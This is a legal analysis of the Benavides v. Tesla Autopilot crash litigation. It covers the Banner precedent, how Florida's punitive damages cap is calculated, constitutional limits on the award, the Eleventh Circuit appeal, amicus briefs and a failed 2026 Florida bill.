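The trial judge allowed the claim for three reasons. Tesla had left a known danger from cross traffic uncorrected while misrepresenting the technology in its advertising. It had let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and it had monitored them through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.

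In February 2025, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Kuntz, writing for three judges, asked whether Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". The judges found no evidence that it knew or should have known this. Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla repeatedly warned against misuse, as other carmakers did. The judges also quoted an earlier opinion saying that the Florida Supreme Court had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in product-liability cases, and thought this was still largely true.

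A lot depends on what "likely" means. Very few Autopilot trips end in a death, so hardly any car on sale could meet the test if "likely" refers to a single drive. If it refers to every car Tesla has sold, some deaths were close to certain. The judges did not discuss the difference.

Kuntz also says little about the marketing. He reasoned that the law could not hold Tesla responsible for leaving out features that did not yet exist and that it had never advertised. But the trial judge had found enough evidence that Tesla misrepresented the technology in its advertising, and Kuntz did not discuss any particular statement. *Banner* is therefore strong authority that warnings and industry practice count against punitive damages, but weaker authority on a case in which a family can identify a specific false claim, prove that managers knew it was false and connect it to the crash.

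### How the Benavides plaintiffs got past Banner

Four months later, Judge Bloom had to decide whether the Key Largo plaintiffs could ask for punitive damages. They said Tesla had known since Joshua Brown's crash in 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot, and had delayed a fix to collect more data from its cars and make more money. They also relied on Tesla's public statements and safety statistics.

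Judge Bloom allowed the punitive damages claims to proceed. In her 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, she cited the federal crash investigators' recommendation that Tesla restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, evidence that Tesla could have done so, and public statements that arguably misrepresented the system's risks. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit.

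She gave two reasons for not following *Banner*. The first was that the appeal court had ruled at the pleading stage, before the parties had fully developed the evidence. Tesla answered in its post-trial motion that Banner's estate had asked for punitive damages after discovery, with a full record. If so, this reason is weak.

Her other reason was that she had evidence the appeal court apparently lacked, of what Tesla knew, what other carmakers had managed to do and what Tesla could have fixed. This reason is more persuasive, although Tesla replied that Banner's estate had produced much the same evidence. The plaintiffs also had McGee's 23 strikeouts in three months, and the *Banner* opinion mentions nothing similar. Tesla's system had repeatedly detected that McGee was not paying attention, whereas Banner had been using Autopilot for about ten seconds when he crashed.

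By the end of the trial, according to Tesla's motion, Judge Bloom had removed three of the supports on which the plaintiffs had relied in June:

- She excluded the federal investigators' conclusions and recommendations because of the statutory ban on using them in lawsuits.
- She ruled that Tesla's handling of the crash data could not justify punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and did not injure anyone.
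- She accepted Tesla's argument that its marketing was not relevant to punitive damages, because it was unrelated to the plaintiffs' injuries.

Punitive damages may punish a company only for conduct that harmed the plaintiff. McGee had never heard Musk's statements, so the court ruled that they could not justify punitive damages. Jurors could still use the statements to decide whether the car was defective.

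The defence law firm WSHB gives a different account, writing that one of the trial's two main questions was whether Tesla's public statements and marketing created a basis for punitive damages. That fits the June order, but Tesla's motion is probably the better guide to what the jury was allowed to consider, because it cites a later ruling.

The remaining grounds for punitive damages were Tesla's development of Autopilot and its response to crashes. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known about dozens of similar accidents, which it had reported to the federal safety regulator in 2018 and 2019, and had kept selling the system without adequate changes. They could also use the three earlier crashes that Judge Bloom had admitted as evidence. One was Banner's, eight weeks before the Key Largo crash. It became part of the case for punitive damages even though a Florida court had refused to let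 Banner's family seek them for his crash.

This is enough to argue that Tesla was slow to act, but it is much more doubtful that it is clear and convincing proof of something like manslaughter. Tesla's monitoring locked McGee out 23 times, which suggests that the company was trying to stop drivers like him and could see it was failing. If jurors punished Tesla for hiding data, as the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings guessed after the verdict, they did so for a reason the judge had ruled out.

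### The February 2026 ruling

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to cancel or reduce the punitive damages. It argued that a reckless driver's crash did not prove that the company itself had shown reckless disregard for human life, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. She refused in a decision that became public on February 20, 2026, and left the $200 million intact, which meant rejecting Tesla's calculation of Florida's cap. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported her view that Tesla had offered no new argument for setting the verdict aside.

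### Three times what?

Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded to each claimant. The limit rises to four times if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its managers knew how dangerous its conduct was. There is no limit if the company specifically intended to harm the victim.

At a hearing, the plaintiffs gave up their argument for a higher limit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla. Electrek reported that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement to limit punitive damages to three times compensation. The dispute is therefore about which compensation figure to multiply.

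Tesla owes $42.57 million of the $129 million in compensation. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), Judge Bloom used the full $129 million.

| Limit | Calculation | Highest punitive award | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's cap, using the full compensation | 3 × $129 million | $387 million, so the $200 million stands | $242.57 million |
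| Florida's cap, using Tesla's share | 3 × $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| The constitutional limit Tesla urges | 1 × $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $0 | $42.57 million |

Using Tesla's share would therefore save the company $72.29 million. Even the higher limit of four times compensation would not allow the full award, because four times Tesla's share is $170.28 million.

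Tesla's best precedent is *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which a jury awarded $300,000 in compensation and $16 million in punitive damages over a smoker's death. The jury found the smoker 50 percent responsible, so the company owed only $150,000 of the compensation. The Florida Supreme Court compared the $16 million with that reduced amount when it considered whether the punishment was out of proportion.

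The Chamber also gives the hypothetical example of a company that is 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Judge Bloom's method it could face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much.

The plaintiffs want the court to use the full figure. The statute's wording gives them some support, since a jury arguably "awards" $129 million before anyone divides it. They could also point out that Tesla's method makes the maximum punishment depend on how careless somebody else was. If McGee had watched the road a little more, Tesla's share and the cap would both have been larger, although its conduct would have been the same. *Coates* also dealt with whether an award was proportionate, which is a slightly different question from how to calculate the cap.

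Still, Tesla has the stronger argument here. The Florida Supreme Court has measured punitive damages against what a defendant must pay, and a federal court applying Florida law would need a good reason to do otherwise. This objection to the judgment looks more likely to succeed than Tesla's others.

### The constitutional limit

The U.S. Constitution also forbids grossly excessive punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punishment compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the government could have imposed for similar conduct. The justices wrote that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages "perhaps only equal to compensatory damages" may be the most the Constitution allows, and Tesla wants that limit applied here.

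The ratio of punitive damages to harm again depends on which compensation figure is used. The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the full amount. The plaintiffs have a stronger case for using the full amount here than under the Florida statute, because the constitutional test concerns the harm they suffered, which the jury put at $129 million. Tesla's supporters reply that this would punish the company for McGee's share of the blame, and a federal appeals court accepted that reasoning in *Clark v. Chrysler* (2006).

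The award is less than twice the maximum federal civil fine for a related series of safety violations, which is $105 million. Tesla instead compared the award with the fine for each car that breaks safety law, about $21,000, which makes the award almost 10,000 times larger. That comparison is strained because the plaintiffs' complaint was about a design Tesla had put in many cars.

It is harder to judge how reprehensible Tesla's conduct was. The Chamber says Tesla was trying to make driving safer and did not act with malice or deceit. But the harm was a death and severe injuries, not just lost money. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over crash data it had said did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The sanctions undermine Tesla's complaint that the plaintiffs invented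 a cover-up, but they came after the verdict and concern what Tesla did after the crash, so they are a poor reason to uphold the punitive damages.

The Eleventh Circuit has not strictly limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation. In two Florida cigarette cases, *Kerrivan* (2020) and *Cote* (2021), it upheld punitive awards of about 1.6 and 3.3 times the compensation. But those companies had deceived smokers for decades, and the judges could decide that Tesla behaved much better than they did and reduce the award without adopting Tesla's limit.

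### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858) to throw out the entire verdict, arguing that the 2019 Model S was not defective, that its warnings were sufficient and that McGee caused the crash. If Tesla wins on any of those points, the punitive damages are thrown out too.

If the verdict survives, the main question is whether *Banner* controls the punitive award. A federal court applying Florida law must follow the state's appeals courts unless there is persuasive evidence that the Florida Supreme Court would disagree. Judge Bloom observed that *Banner* has no more authority than any other Florida appellate decision, and she relied on earlier rulings that allowed punitive damages when a company knew of a danger and failed to warn about it. The Eleventh Circuit could also ask the Florida Supreme Court to settle the question.

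Three outside briefs supporting Tesla are dated July 9, 2026. In one, the Washington Legal Foundation proposes that courts not award punitive damages in a strict-liability case if the maker complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than somebody else.

The last of these rules would protect a carmaker in almost every case about a distracted driver, however badly the carmaker had behaved, because jurors will usually blame the driver more. The rule about industry standards goes further than some of the Foundation's own authorities, including a Florida federal decision that treats compliance as evidence against punitive damages but not as decisive. The rule about reducing risk is more persuasive, because Tesla had studied how drivers used Autopilot and had improved its warnings, and a company that does that looks careless at worst.

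The Foundation also cites *Schemel v. General Motors* (1967), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold GM liable for encouraging reckless driving by advertising its cars' speed. The comparison is awkward because GM's cars really were fast and people already knew that speeding was dangerous, whereas the complaint about Autopilot is that Tesla made a dangerous habit look safe.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for leaving out features only because the car had Autopilot, so the company could have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. The usual reply is that a carmaker can keep the technology and stop exaggerating it. But this reply is harder to use in defence of the $200 million in punitive damages, because Judge Bloom ruled that marketing had no bearing on them.

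Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the third brief with his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia. They want the court to reverse the judgment, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. State attorneys general often file briefs about punitive damages. Electrek noted that about three weeks earlier, Uthmeier's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to one of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida. The firm has many clients, and there is no evidence that the donation was connected to Tesla.

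The plaintiffs argue that the award should stand because Tesla knew for years that Autopilot encouraged drivers to be reckless and chose not to fix it. The Chamber's case page listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and the Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

### Florida's attempt to change the law

Tesla's supporters have also tried to change Florida law. Senate Bill 1616, which Republican senator Tom Leek filed for the 2026 session, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 13.

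Leek can file the bill again next session, and he is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections. A new law would probably not undo the Benavides verdict, because Florida courts generally do not apply new limits on liability to past injuries. But it could prevent families in future crashes from winning punitive damages, even if they had much better evidence about the marketing than the Key Largo plaintiffs did.
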